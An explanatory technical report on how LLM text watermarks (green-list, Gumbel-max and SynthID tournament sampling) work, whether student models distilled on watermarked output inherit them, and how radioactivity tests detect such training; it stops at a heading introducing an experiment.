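# What Happens to Models Trained on Watermarked AI Text

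## How text watermarks and distillation work

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. The company that runs the model uses a secret key to add the pattern as the model writes. Anyone with the key can later test a passage for the pattern, usually to tell machine-written text from human writing. In distillation, a developer uses generated text to train a new model (the student) to imitate an existing and often stronger one (the teacher). This report is about what, if anything, the student inherits when the teacher's text is watermarked.

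The watermark is not part of the teacher's neural network. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk from November 2022, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described his own scheme as a kind of wrapper. The network computes as before, and only the last step, picking a word, changes. A student trained on the output receives neither the wrapper nor the key, only a large amount of text in which certain words follow certain other words slightly more often than they otherwise would. Whether this faint pattern survives training, and whether it harms the student, depends on how the marking works.

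### From probabilities to words

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A typical vocabulary holds 50,000 tokens or more. At each step the network gives every token a number called a logit. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Sampling means drawing one token at random according to those probabilities. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

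Temperature is a setting that controls how random the choice of token is. The program divides the logits by the temperature before applying softmax. Two tokens with logits 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73% and 27% at temperature 1, but 88% and 12% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most likely token. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the vocabulary. It is high at the start of a story, where hundreds of words could plausibly come next, and close to zero after "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", where "dog" is almost certain.

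Every watermark described here relies on entropy in the model's choice of tokens. A provider can steer that choice without readers noticing when several tokens would work equally well, but not when only one would.

The steering comes from a pseudorandom function, which always returns the same result for the same input but whose results look random to anyone without the key. In the schemes below, the input is the secret key and the last *k* tokens of the text, called the watermark window. Because the window is part of the text, a detector with the key can recompute every result later without seeing the prompt or running the model.

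A short window makes the watermark more robust to edits, because changing one token affects the scores of only that token and the *k* tokens after it. But short windows recur often, and the watermark favors the same tokens each time. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) found that short windows made models repeat themselves, sometimes badly enough to make the text unusable.

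### The green list

The simplest of the three main schemes comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. At each step the sampler does the following:

1. It hashes the last *k* tokens with the secret key, which means scrambling them into a single number. (The original version uses *k* = 1.)
2. It uses that number to split the vocabulary at random into a green list, holding a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
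3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies softmax and samples as usual.

Adding δ = 2 to a green token's logit multiplies its odds against any red token by *e*², or about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and all tokens are equally likely, the chance of drawing a green one rises from 25% to 71%. But if a red token starts with a 99% probability, it keeps a 93% chance even when every other token is green. The boost therefore has the most effect when several tokens are plausible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a "hard" version that bans red tokens outright. The soft version is preferable because the hard one would sometimes prevent a model from writing "Obama" after "Barack".

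Detection is a matter of counting. The detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many of the *T* tokens in the passage are green. Text written without knowledge of the key should hit the green list about γ*T* times by luck. The *z*-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

*z* = (green count − γ*T*) / √(γ(1 − γ)*T*)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues show a 36-token passage watermarked with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. By chance, 0.25 × 36 = 9 of its tokens would be green on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 × 36), or about 2.6. The passage contains 28 green tokens, so *z* is (28 − 9) / 2.6, or roughly 7.3.

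A *z*-score can be converted into a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the text carried no watermark. The *p*-value is the area under the normal curve to the right of *z*. For *z* = 7.3 that area is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, or close to one in eight trillion. (The paper prints 7.4 and 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ for the same passage, but the difference doesn't matter here.) A common threshold is *z* = 4, which should flag about one unmarked text in 30,000. With γ = 0.5, δ = 2 and passages of 200 tokens, Kirchenbauer and colleagues caught 98.4% of watermarked texts at that threshold. The ones they missed were mostly low in entropy, often passages the model had memorised from human authors.

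The bell curve is only an approximation, and it makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If every token has an independent 25% chance of being green, the exact binomial probability of 28 or more greens in 36 tokens is about 5 × 10⁻¹¹. That is still overwhelming evidence, but the probability is about 350 times larger than the one from the bell curve. The gap matters to anyone who plans to accuse somebody based on a very small *p*-value, and Fernandez and colleagues recommend the exact calculation.

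They also found a worse problem with repeated text. In a million tests on unwatermarked Wikipedia passages, the *z*-test raised false alarms far more often than theory predicted, and part of the excess remained even with exact probabilities because some text was repeated. When the same window and token recur, the pseudorandom function returns the same colour. If a pair matches the watermark by chance, the test therefore counts ten repeats of it as ten pieces of evidence when there is only one. One unwatermarked passage about an insect genus, full of repeated line breaks, received a *p*-value of 10⁻²¹.

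*ByteMark* (2026), which proposes a byte-level watermark, gives a formula for the effect of repetition. The variance of the naive score, which should be 1, becomes the sum of the squared repeat counts divided by the number of tokens scored. If a text has 100 scored tokens made up of 25 distinct window-token pairs, each occurring four times, the variance is 25 × 16 / 100 = 4. The standard deviation is therefore 2, and an apparent *z* of 4 is really a *z* of 2. A score that seems to occur once in 30,000 texts actually occurs about once in 44. Counting each window-token pair only once corrects this. With that correction, Fernandez and colleagues measured false-alarm rates that matched the theory almost perfectly, except for a slight excess when *k* = 0.

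### Gumbel-max

Aaronson devised his scheme at OpenAI in 2022. As he later explained in *Theory and AI Alignment*, it changes only how the sampler uses the model's probabilities, leaving the logits unchanged, and it needs a temperature above zero. It is called Gumbel-max because the rule can also be written using a type of random noise called Gumbel noise.

The secret key and the window assign each token in the vocabulary a pseudorandom number *R* between 0 and 1. If *p* is the probability the model gives a token, the sampler picks the token with the highest value of *R*^(1/*p*). Say the model offers three candidates:

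| Candidate | *p* | *R* | *R*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| large | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| big | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| huge | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 |

The sampler writes "big", although "large" was likelier, because "big" combined a fair probability with a high *R*.

If the *R* values are truly random, this rule preserves the model's probabilities exactly. It works as if each token had an alarm clock set to go off at a random time, with the clocks of likelier tokens tending to ring sooner. The rule selects the token whose clock rings first. The ringing time is −ln *R* / *p*, which follows an exponential distribution with rate *p*, and the token with the highest *R*^(1/*p*) has the earliest time. By a standard result, each clock's chance of ringing first is proportional to its rate, so a token with probability 0.3 is selected 30% of the time, as in ordinary sampling.

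The detector recomputes *R* for each token that actually appears in the text and adds up the scores:

*S* = −Σ ln(1 − *R*)

In unmarked text, the *R* values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each token adds 1 to *S* on average, so *S* is close to the number of tokens, *T*. If the detector again skips repeats, *S* follows a gamma distribution, which gives an exact *p*-value without the bell curve.

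The *R* values in watermarked text tend to be high. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Gumbel-max variant from Meta, proves that how high they are depends on how much choice the model had. A token that the model considered certain adds 1 to the score on average, the same as in unmarked text. A token with a probability of one half adds 1.5, and one with a probability of a quarter adds about 2.08. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens that each had a probability of one half would therefore score around 300. Unmarked text of the same length scores around 200, with a standard deviation of about 14, so the gap is about seven standard deviations.

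Once the key is fixed, sampling is deterministic, so the same prompt always produces the same response, even when a user asks for a second attempt. The text can also fall into a loop when a window of tokens recurs. TextSeal reduces these problems by switching randomly between two keys from token to token, which somewhat weakens detection.

### Tournament sampling

SynthID-Text, Google's watermark for its Gemini chatbot, keeps some true randomness in the process. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the process with a three-round tournament.

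The sampler first draws eight candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities, and a likely token is usually drawn more than once. The key and the window (four tokens in their experiments) then give every token in the vocabulary three pseudorandom scores of 0 or 1, one for each round. In round one, the sampler pairs the candidates at random and keeps the token with the higher first-round score in each pair, breaking ties at random. It then compares the four remaining candidates in pairs on their second-round scores, and the last two on their third-round scores. The winner becomes the next token of the text.

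Since winners tend to have high scores, the detector averages all the token scores in a passage. In unmarked text the average is about one half. When two different tokens compete in a single match, the winner has a score of 1 in three of the four equally likely combinations of 0 and 1. But if both contestants are the same token, the winner's score is 1 only half the time, as in unmarked text. This happens more often when entropy is low, so low entropy weakens this watermark as it does the others.

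Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds. Running them literally would take more than a billion candidates for every token, so practical versions compute how each round shifts the probabilities and then make one ordinary random draw. Each round adds evidence but uses up some of the available entropy, so later rounds add less. Sander and colleagues therefore give the early rounds more weight when they detect SynthID-Text. They convert the weighted average into a *z*-score and a *p*-value, much as for the green list. Dathathri and colleagues mostly rely instead on a detector trained on examples of watermarked and unwatermarked text. Sander and colleagues reject that detector for their purposes because it doesn't guarantee a limit on false alarms, which a test needs if it is meant to support an accusation.

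### What "distortion-free" promises

Gumbel-max and the two-contestant tournament are distortion-free watermarks, which means that, averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps exactly the probability the model gave it.

The green list fails this test, although Fernandez and colleagues state that its bias cancels out over keys. The bias does cancel when all candidate tokens are equally likely, but it can remain when they are not. For example, a model might have only two possible tokens at a step and give the first a probability of 90%, with each key making one token green and the other red. With δ = 2, the first token's probability rises to 98.5% under keys that make it green and falls to 55% under keys that make it red. The average is 77%, so the watermark makes the more likely token less common overall.

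The distortion-free guarantee holds only on average over all possible keys, but a deployed system uses a particular key, which its operator may keep for a long time. Under one fixed key, the preferences do not cancel. In the example above, whenever the same window comes up with the same probabilities, Gumbel-max will write "big" again and never "large". A reader cannot notice this from a single response, but a million responses from one teacher are skewed in a consistent direction, and people collect datasets like this for distillation.

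*Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes watermarks that preserve the model's probabilities for a single token, for one whole response, and across many responses. Existing schemes can preserve them for one whole response. The paper proves that no watermark can preserve them across many responses once keys collide, which happens when the same secret key is used with the same window a second time. A watermark that left no bias across many responses would carry no signal for a detector to find.

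Changing the key often makes false alarms more likely, because the detector has to try every key ever used and each try could wrongly flag a text. If the false-alarm rate for one key is *p*, then for *M* keys it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*. At one in 10,000 per key, a provider with 10,000 keys would wrongly flag 63% of unmarked texts. It could require stronger evidence before flagging a text, but then it would miss more of its own text. Wu and colleagues conclude that the number of keys must be finite and that collisions are inevitable.

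As a partial remedy, SynthID-Text can keep a list of the windows it has already used and switch the watermark off when one of them recurs. The list usually restarts with each response, so the guarantee covers one response at a time. Dathathri and colleagues note that keeping the list for longer would extend the guarantee to more responses, but would weaken detection and require more computation.

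### Two ways to distil a model

*On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two forms of distillation by what the student's developer gets from the teacher.

In distillation from text, the teacher answers a set of prompts and the developer trains the student on the answers. Training adjusts the student's parameters to make each token the teacher wrote more probable given the text before it. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log of the probability the student gives to the teacher's token. The teacher and student can have different vocabularies and designs because the student trains only on the teacher's text. Sander and colleagues used this method to test TextSeal. A teacher with 14 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on 5,000 mathematics problems, a filter removed more than half of the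 solutions because they had wrong answers or other faults, and a student with 3 billion parameters trained on the rest.

Distillation from token probabilities gives the student much more information than training on generated text. At every position, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all 50,000 or so possible tokens, rather than learning from a single token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the teacher's owner applies the watermark before handing over the probabilities, the student trains directly on the watermarked distribution, which includes the boosted probabilities of the green tokens and those of all the red ones. The training text doesn't need a watermark, because the watermark is already in the probabilities, and Gu and colleagues used ordinary web text. The advantage is smaller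 for Gumbel-max, because a fixed key puts all the probability on one token.

In practice, only the teacher's owner, or someone working with a model whose parameters are public, can use the second method. Companies usually sell access to a model through an API, an interface that takes in a prompt and returns text. Matching probabilities requires the full list of probabilities for every position, and the student must share the teacher's vocabulary so that the two lists line up. An owner might have good reason to use this method. Gu and colleagues, for example, were interested in releasing open models that produce watermarked text by themselves, with no special sampler for users to switch off.

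A competitor copying a model through its API has only the model's text output to train on. Each training step raises the student's probability for a token the teacher generated, including tokens generated only because the watermark key favoured them.

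## Why a student can learn the watermark

A single training step barely changes the student, but over a whole dataset the steps move its probabilities towards the teacher's probabilities after watermarking.

### What the training objectives reward

Let *q*(*v*) be the probability that the watermarked teacher writes token *v* at some point in a text, and *p*(*v*) the student's probability for the same token at the same point. When Gu and colleagues train a student on text, they minimise

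*L*(text) = average over responses of Σₜ −log *p*(*x*ₜ)

where *x*ₜ is the *t*-th token the teacher wrote. When they train it on token probabilities, they minimise

*L*(probabilities) = average over texts of Σₜ Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when the student's probabilities equal the watermarked ones and positive otherwise.

The two losses have the same minimum. Suppose one context came up again and again in the teacher's text. Token *v* would follow it with frequency *q*(*v*), so the average text loss there would be

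−Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log *p*(*v*) = −Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log *q*(*v*) + Σᵥ *q*(*v*) log(*q*(*v*) / *p*(*v*))

The first term on the right is the entropy of the watermarked teacher, which does not depend on the student. The second is the divergence used in the other method. Training on text therefore also pushes *p* towards *q*, but it estimates *q* from one sampled token at a time.

When the student trains on a token the teacher wrote, the update raises the student's logit for that token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the student's probability for it. The update also lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. Averaged over many occurrences of the same context, the push on token *v* is *q*(*v*) − *p*(*v*), the teacher's probability minus the student's, which is zero only when the two are equal.

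Students even learn the defects of watermarked text, such as repetition. When Gu and colleagues applied Gumbel-max with *k* = 2, 34% of the three-token sequences in the teacher's passages repeated an earlier one, compared with 3% for the unmarked model. The student trained on those passages also reached 34%. A student that learned from the teacher's probabilities on ordinary web text reached 11%, which Gu and colleagues suspect is because it never trained on the teacher's repetitive passages.

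### An example with two synonyms

Suppose the teacher has reached a point where "large" and "big" each have a probability of 50%. The provider uses a green list with γ = 0.25 and δ = 2. If "large" is green and "big" is red, the boost multiplies the odds by *e*², and the probability of "large" becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88%. Other windows give other colours:

| Colours after the window | Share of windows | Probability of "large" |
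|---|---|---|
| only "large" is green | 18.75% | 88% |
| only "big" is green | 18.75% | 12% |
| both have the same colour | 62.5% | 50% |

In a window of the first kind, a student that starts at 50% has an average loss of 0.69. Moving to 88% lowers it to 0.37, so training pushes the student toward 88%.

Gumbel-max creates a stronger preference. When two candidates are equally likely, it picks the one with the higher pseudorandom number *R*. Under a fixed key, it makes the same choice every time the window recurs with those probabilities, so the student's target probability for that synonym is 100%. If *R* is 0.9 for "big" and 0.3 for "large", Gumbel-max picks "big" unless the surrounding text makes "large" more than 92% likely. One round of tournament sampling would raise the higher-scoring synonym's probability from 50% to only 75%, but over 30 rounds the preference usually becomes nearly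 as strong as under Gumbel-max.

Wu and colleagues derive that when a window recurs under the same key, Gumbel-max moves 1 − Σ*p*² of the probability on average over keys, where the sum runs over the model's original probabilities. For two equally likely synonyms, that is 0.5. The green list in the table moves 0.38 in three windows out of eight and nothing in the rest, an average of 0.14. So although Gumbel-max counts as distortion-free, it gives the student a preference more than three times as strong as the green list does in the average window.

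Most training sets mix watermarked text with other text, so the student's target is also a mixture. If 10% of the examples of a window come from the watermarked teacher and the rest are neutral, the target probability for the green synonym is 54% instead of 88%.

The same reasoning applies to a provider that marks half of its text with one key and half with another. A detector using one key finds no watermark in text marked with the other, so each key's excess of green tokens should halve, and so should its *z*-score. When Gu and colleagues used one key with *k* = 1, the student's 200-token passages had a median *p*-value of 8 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to a *z* of about 4.8. Half that *z* would give a *p*-value of 0.008. With two keys, they measured 0.01 for one and 0.03 for the other, a slightly weaker signal than predicted. The Gumbel-max trace shrank by more than half.

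### Why overall word use hardly changes

The probability of "large" still averages 50% over the windows in the table, because the windows that favour it balance the ones that favour "big". With a finite number of windows, the balance is close but not exact. If the pair came up equally often after 1,000 different windows, the overall share of "large" would be 50% with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. In real text, a few common windows account for much of a word's use, so the share can be somewhat further from 50%.

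When the candidates aren't equally likely, the green list also flattens the probabilities a little, as in the earlier example where a 90% token fell to 77% on average. This average shift is the same whichever key the provider picks, so it is not evidence of a particular key.

The exception is a watermark with *k* = 0, which ignores the preceding text and uses one green list everywhere. If "large" is on that list and "big" is not, "large" has a probability of 88% after every window, and no window favors "big" to balance it. The student can then learn the watermark as a simple change in how common each word is.

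The formula for the green list shows how much easier this is. The watermarked probabilities are

*q* = softmax(log *p*₀ + δ*g*)

where *p*₀ is the teacher's original distribution and *g* is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones. Because *g* depends only on the window, a student that knew *p*₀ would need only a table of *g* values to reproduce the watermark. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the table has 50,000 entries at *k* = 0, 2.5 billion at *k* = 1 and 125 trillion at *k* = 2.

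The formula also explains why the preference can appear in answers to new questions. The watermark's boost depends only on the last *k* tokens, while the teacher's original probabilities depend on all the preceding text. A student that has learned to favour "large" after "a very" can therefore do so in any text where "a very" occurs.

### Limits on what the student can learn

The student can't learn this table by a shortcut, because the pseudorandom function makes the green lists of different windows uncorrelated, as Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) point out in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*. The student can see a thousand examples of what follows "a very" and learn nothing about which tokens are green after "the most". It has to learn each window separately, and can learn only about windows that occur in its training data.

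The number of possible windows is the vocabulary size to the power *k*. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 windows at *k* = 1, 2.5 billion at *k* = 2 and about 6 × 10¹⁸ at *k* = 4. Sander and colleagues trained their students on about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. If language used all windows equally, each one-token window would occur about 280 times in that dataset, but fewer than 0.6% of the two-token windows could occur.

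Some word sequences are much more common than others, which helps the student. Pairs such as "of the" appear thousands of times, while most possible pairs never appear. But as *k* grows, the windows that still recur are increasingly parts of stock phrases, which often leave little choice about the next word. After "on the other", the next word is usually "hand", whatever the key. Longer windows should therefore leave a weaker trace, and they do in measurements, though the TextSeal students still inherited a detectable one at *k* = 3.

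Some implementations have fewer distinct green lists than this count. For windows of two or more tokens, Gu and colleagues add up the tokens' ID numbers before hashing, so "very large" and "large very" produce the same list. With 50,000 tokens, there are only about 100,000 possible lists at *k* = 2. Their students still learned that watermark only weakly, presumably because ID numbers are arbitrary labels and their sums form no pattern that a network can easily use. One student learned it better when trained five times longer on more text, which lowered its median *p*-value from 0.1 to 0.012.

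Low entropy limits the trace even when windows recur often. In the original green-list paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure how much choice the model has with a quantity they call spike entropy:

*S* = Σ *p* / (1 + *cp*)

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and *c* is a constant that depends on γ and δ. For γ = 0.25 and δ = 2, *c* is about 1.85, and the expected share of green tokens is provably at least 0.71 times the average *S*. If the model is certain of every token, *S* is 0.35 and the bound is 25%, which is the expected share in unmarked text. If the probability is spread over thousands of tokens, *S* is close to 1 and the bound rises to about 71%.

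Exact calculations for two-token choices show the same pattern. The watermarked teacher picks a green token 39% of the time when two synonyms have a probability of 50% each, but only 26% of the time, one percentage point above chance, when one candidate has 99% and the other 1%. Even a perfect copy of the teacher would show almost no trace of the watermark at such lopsided positions. Experiments with TextSeal are consistent with this. When Sander and colleagues gave high-entropy positions more weight in testing a student, the *p*-value fell from about 10⁻⁸⁴ to 10⁻¹¹⁰.

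### How a weak trace becomes detectable

A student that has seen a little watermarked text might write 26% green tokens instead of 25%. Nobody could notice this in one answer, but small excesses add up over long texts. If ε is the excess share of green tokens and *N* the number of tokens scored, the *z*-score from the previous section becomes

*z* = ε√*N* / √(γ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.25 and an excess of one percentage point, the results are:

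| Tokens scored | Green by chance | Green with the trace | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 52 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,600 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 260,000 | 23 |

At 10,000 tokens, luck alone would produce such a score about once in 100 tries. At a million tokens, luck is no longer a plausible explanation. Reaching the common threshold of *z* = 4 takes about 30,000 tokens. An excess one-tenth the size takes a hundred times as many tokens, or about three million. This is why Sander and colleagues scored up to millions of tokens in their radioactivity tests, far more than an ordinary watermark detector does.

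Sampling settings also affect how easily a tester can detect the watermark, because the student has learned it as probabilities. Suppose the student slightly prefers a green synonym, 55% to 45%. It writes that synonym 55% of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0. For one student model trained by Gu and colleagues, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced the median *p*-value from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁹.

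Large samples also magnify small errors in the test. If a model that never trained on marked text happens to favour the green tokens of one key by just 0.2 percentage points, a million tokens give a *z* of 4.6. In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) found that one of two keys consistently scored higher than the other, even on models with no such training. They attribute this to chance interactions between the key, the test documents and what the model had already learned.

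### What the theory predicts for behaviour

Cryptographers call a watermark undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell marked text from unmarked text, however many responses it collects. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of watermarks for AI-generated content, point out that such a watermark cannot harm any downstream task and that nobody can learn its key from the text. Training a student and giving it an exam is itself an efficient program, so if students trained on marked text reliably did worse, their scores could be used to tell marked text from unmarked text.

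The schemes described here don't meet that standard when a provider keeps one key and a short window. The same preferences recur, so a student can learn them, but an outsider who collects enough text can also find them. In their 2026 paper, Kirchenbauer and colleagues call it an open question whether a watermark can leave a detectable trace in a student while remaining indistinguishable from ordinary text to anyone without the key.

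Weakening the recurring preferences also makes the watermark harder to detect. Wu and colleagues designed a scheme, the beta-watermark, that leaves more of each choice to true randomness. As they increased the randomness, the share of marked texts they detected at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 fell from 90% to 25%.

The case for expecting little harm is less rigorous for watermarks that a student can learn. The hash assigns preferences regardless of meaning. It favours "large" after one window and "big" after another, and is just as likely to favour a correct word as an incorrect one. A student's skill at arithmetic or its tendency to refuse dangerous requests depends on patterns that hold across many contexts. The keyed preferences should mostly cancel over many windows, leaving the student with odd local habits of word choice but much the same skills and values.

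The cancellation fails if a single window recurs at a point that decides the rest of the answer. Suppose a teacher would output "Yes" and "No" equally often after "Answer:" without the watermark, and the key makes only "Yes" green. With the watermark, the teacher outputs "Yes" 88% of the time, and a student trained on its answers learns the bias towards "Yes". Chat models are vulnerable to this because the same few formatting tokens can precede every reply, and the first words often determine whether the model helps or refuses. A watermark with *k* = 0 has a related risk because it favours the same words everywhere, which may include words like "not" or "sorry".

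This prediction needs testing. Researchers can train some students on watermarked text and others on unwatermarked text from the same teacher, then compare the students' general skills and the opening words of their replies to harmful requests.

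## The statistical test for training on watermarked text

Suppose a provider suspects that a developer trained a student on its watermarked text. A slight excess of green tokens in the student's output is evidence only if the provider knows how often a clean student, one that never trained on the marked text, would show the same excess by chance. The provider usually can't measure this by experiment, because it would have to train many copies of the student without the suspect text. Instead, it can choose a mark at random and apply it to the data before anyone trains on it. It can then calculate the probability of a chance match from how it drew the mark, regardless of which student it tests. Researchers first tried this on images.

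### Marked images

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020), in *Radioactive data*, wanted to tell whether someone had trained an image classifier on a particular collection of photographs. They took the name from the radioactive markers used in medicine. Classifiers learn to ignore anything that doesn't help them recognise what is in a picture, including ordinary watermarks, so the researchers designed a mark that does help.

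A classifier turns each image into a list of *d* numbers, called features, and has a list of *d* weights for each class, such as "terrier". It picks the class whose weights line up best with the features. Sablayrolles and colleagues drew a random direction *u* in feature space for each class. They then altered the pixels of that class's images, too slightly for a viewer to notice, to shift the features along *u*. A shift along *u* is then weak evidence for the class, so training a network on these images tilts the class's weights towards *u*.

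The test measures that tilt as a cosine similarity, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for identical ones. In a clean network the weights are independent of *u*, so the similarity has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*. ResNet-18, the network in most of the experiments, has *d* = 512 features, so the standard deviation is about 0.044. Because the exact distribution is known, each class yields a *p*-value. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling independent tests, combines the *p*-values of all 1,000 classes by adding up −2 ln *p*, so tilts too small to notice in any one class can be conclusive together.

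A new network has its own features, which may not match those the researchers used for marking. The researchers therefore used unmarked images to fit a linear map between the two sets of features before comparing directions.

Sablayrolles and colleagues trained networks from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled images, after marking 1% of the images. They report a *p*-value of 10⁻⁴ for ResNet-18, with no noticeable loss of accuracy. Three other network designs, also trained with 1% of the images marked, gave about 10⁻⁷, 4 × 10⁻⁶ and 0.007. Two downloaded clean networks gave 0.15 and 0.51, which is unremarkable because *p*-values for clean networks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

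They also tried a backdoor, blending a fixed noise pattern into the images of one class. The trained network reacted to the pattern, but it also reacted to any similar noise, so the reaction could not prove that the network had trained on their images.

This test requires the network's weights. Without them, the researchers compared how well the network classified marked and unmarked images, and could detect training on marked images only when at least 20% of the training images carried the mark. They did better by training a second network to imitate the first one's output probabilities and then testing the second network's weights. This gave a *p*-value below 10⁻³ when at least 2% of the first network's training images were marked.

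### Defining radioactivity for text

In 2024, Sander and colleagues applied the idea to language models. A text watermark is relevant to a language model's task, because that task is to predict the tokens that the watermark influenced. The provider can therefore rely on the watermark it already uses to recognise its own text, instead of adding a special mark for training data.

Sander and colleagues define radioactivity relative to a statistical test. A dataset is α-radioactive for a given test if the test can reject, with a *p*-value below α, a null hypothesis that covers every student not trained on that dataset. A model is α-radioactive if the test can do the same with a null hypothesis that covers every student not trained on any of the model's outputs. A smaller α means stronger radioactivity. The same dataset can therefore be 10⁻³⁰-radioactive for one test and undetectable for another.

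For a green-list watermark, the null hypothesis is that each scored token has an independent chance γ of being green. If *s* of the *N* scored tokens are green, the *p*-value is the exact binomial probability of *s* or more:

*p* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) γ^*i* (1 − γ)^(*N* − *i*), summed from *i* = *s* to *N*

C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* tokens out of *N*. The test for Gumbel-max works the same way but uses the gamma distribution instead of the binomial.

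The tester's access to the student determines which tokens it can score. With open access, the tester can run any text through the student and see its next-token probabilities. With closed access, the tester can only send prompts and read the answers, as with most chatbots.

The tests also differ in what the tester knows about the training data. In a supervised test, the tester has the teacher outputs that the developer may have used, for instance because the developer bought them through an identifiable account and the provider kept a copy. The developer may have trained on only some of them, and Sander and colleagues call that fraction the degree of supervision, *d*. If the provider stored a million answers and the developer trained on 50,000 of them, *d* is 5%. In an unsupervised test, *d* is close to zero, because the developer used other accounts to hide its identity or collected the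 text elsewhere. Sander and colleagues consider this the most realistic case.

### Scoring predictions with open access

Running the ordinary watermark detector on text the student writes freely is a weak test. The student can have learned preferences only for windows in its training data, and every other window it writes adds noise.

With open access, the tester can choose the windows. Sander and colleagues call their method the reading mode:

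1. Feed the student a passage of the teacher's watermarked text.
2. At each position, find the token that the student considers most likely to come next.
3. Use the secret key and the last *k* tokens of the passage to work out the green list for that position.
4. Add one to the score if the student's predicted token is green.
5. Move on to the next position in the passage, whatever the student predicted.

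Suppose the passage reads "a very large house" and *k* is 2. After "a very", the student's top prediction might be "big". The tester checks whether "big" is on the green list for "a very" and ignores the teacher's "large". The passage's own tokens never count towards the score. The teacher wrote them with the key, so too many of them are green, and the tester would learn nothing about the student by counting them.

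Reading mode helps because the student makes its predictions from the same preceding text, and the same window, that the teacher had when its watermark was applied. Taking only the student's top prediction also helps, for the same reason that sampling at temperature zero does.

In a supervised test, the tester uses the stored outputs as passages. In an unsupervised test, the tester uses the teacher to generate new watermarked text of the kind the developer probably collected, such as English dialogues. The student was not trained on these passages, but many of their windows also occur in its training text. A provider that doesn't know what kind of text the developer collected can test several kinds and combine the *p*-values with Fisher's method.

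### Filtering windows with closed access

With closed access, the tester can't control the text before each prediction, so it has to send prompts and score the tokens that the student writes in its answers. In a supervised test, it can at least send the questions that the student may have trained on, which makes the student likely to reproduce parts of the teacher's answers.

Sander and colleagues reduce the noise by scoring a token only if the window before it is on a list of windows likely to have been in the training data. In a supervised test, the list contains every window in the stored outputs. In an unsupervised test, the tester uses the teacher to generate a large amount of new watermarked text and lists the windows in that text. The filter depends only on the window, not on the colour of the token that follows, so it doesn't favour green tokens.

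In a supervised test of a student whose training data was 1% watermarked, scoring 75,000 tokens gave a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁸ without the filter and 10⁻¹² with it. By the binomial formula, these values correspond to green-token rates roughly 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points higher than expected by chance, respectively.

### Why copied tokens cause false alarms

Both methods give the student watermarked text as input, which creates a problem that ordinary watermark detection doesn't have. Language models tend to repeat tokens from their input, and tokens repeated from watermarked text are green more often than chance would predict, even if the student was never trained on watermarked text.

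Sander and colleagues give the example of the passage "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." Suppose "nice" is green after "weather is". After the second "The weather is", almost any competent model will predict "nice" because the same sentence is already in its context. The prediction is green because the teacher generated a green word the first time. With closed access, the clearest case is a watermarked prompt that asks the student to repeat a sentence.

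The tester therefore follows two rules. The first, as in ordinary detection, is to score each combination of window and next token only once. The second is to skip any token whose window has already appeared in the student's input. With closed access, this excludes every window in the prompt. With open access, it excludes every window that occurred earlier in the passage, so the tester scores the prediction after the first "weather is" and skips the one after the second.

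To check the rules, Sander and colleagues scored a million tokens from a student model trained on the same kind of data without a watermark. A valid test's *p*-values should average 0.5 for this model, with a standard deviation of about 0.29.

| Access | Average *p*-value with both rules | Average *p*-value when only repeats are removed |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

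The closed-access result in the last column is a false positive with an extremely small *p*-value, and removing repeats did not prevent it. Very little copying is enough to cause one. With γ = 0.25, a million tokens should contain 250,000 green ones, and about 5,000 more lower the *p*-value to 10⁻³⁰. A student that occasionally copies from its prompts can easily produce the extra 5,000.

With both rules in place, the test is valid because the number of green tokens a clean student chooses follows the binomial distribution. The hash colours each combination of window and token as if by an independent coin toss that comes up green with probability γ. The student's choices can't depend on these tosses, because the student has never encountered the key in training and the tester has excluded the tokens whose colour it could have picked up from its context.

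### The experiment

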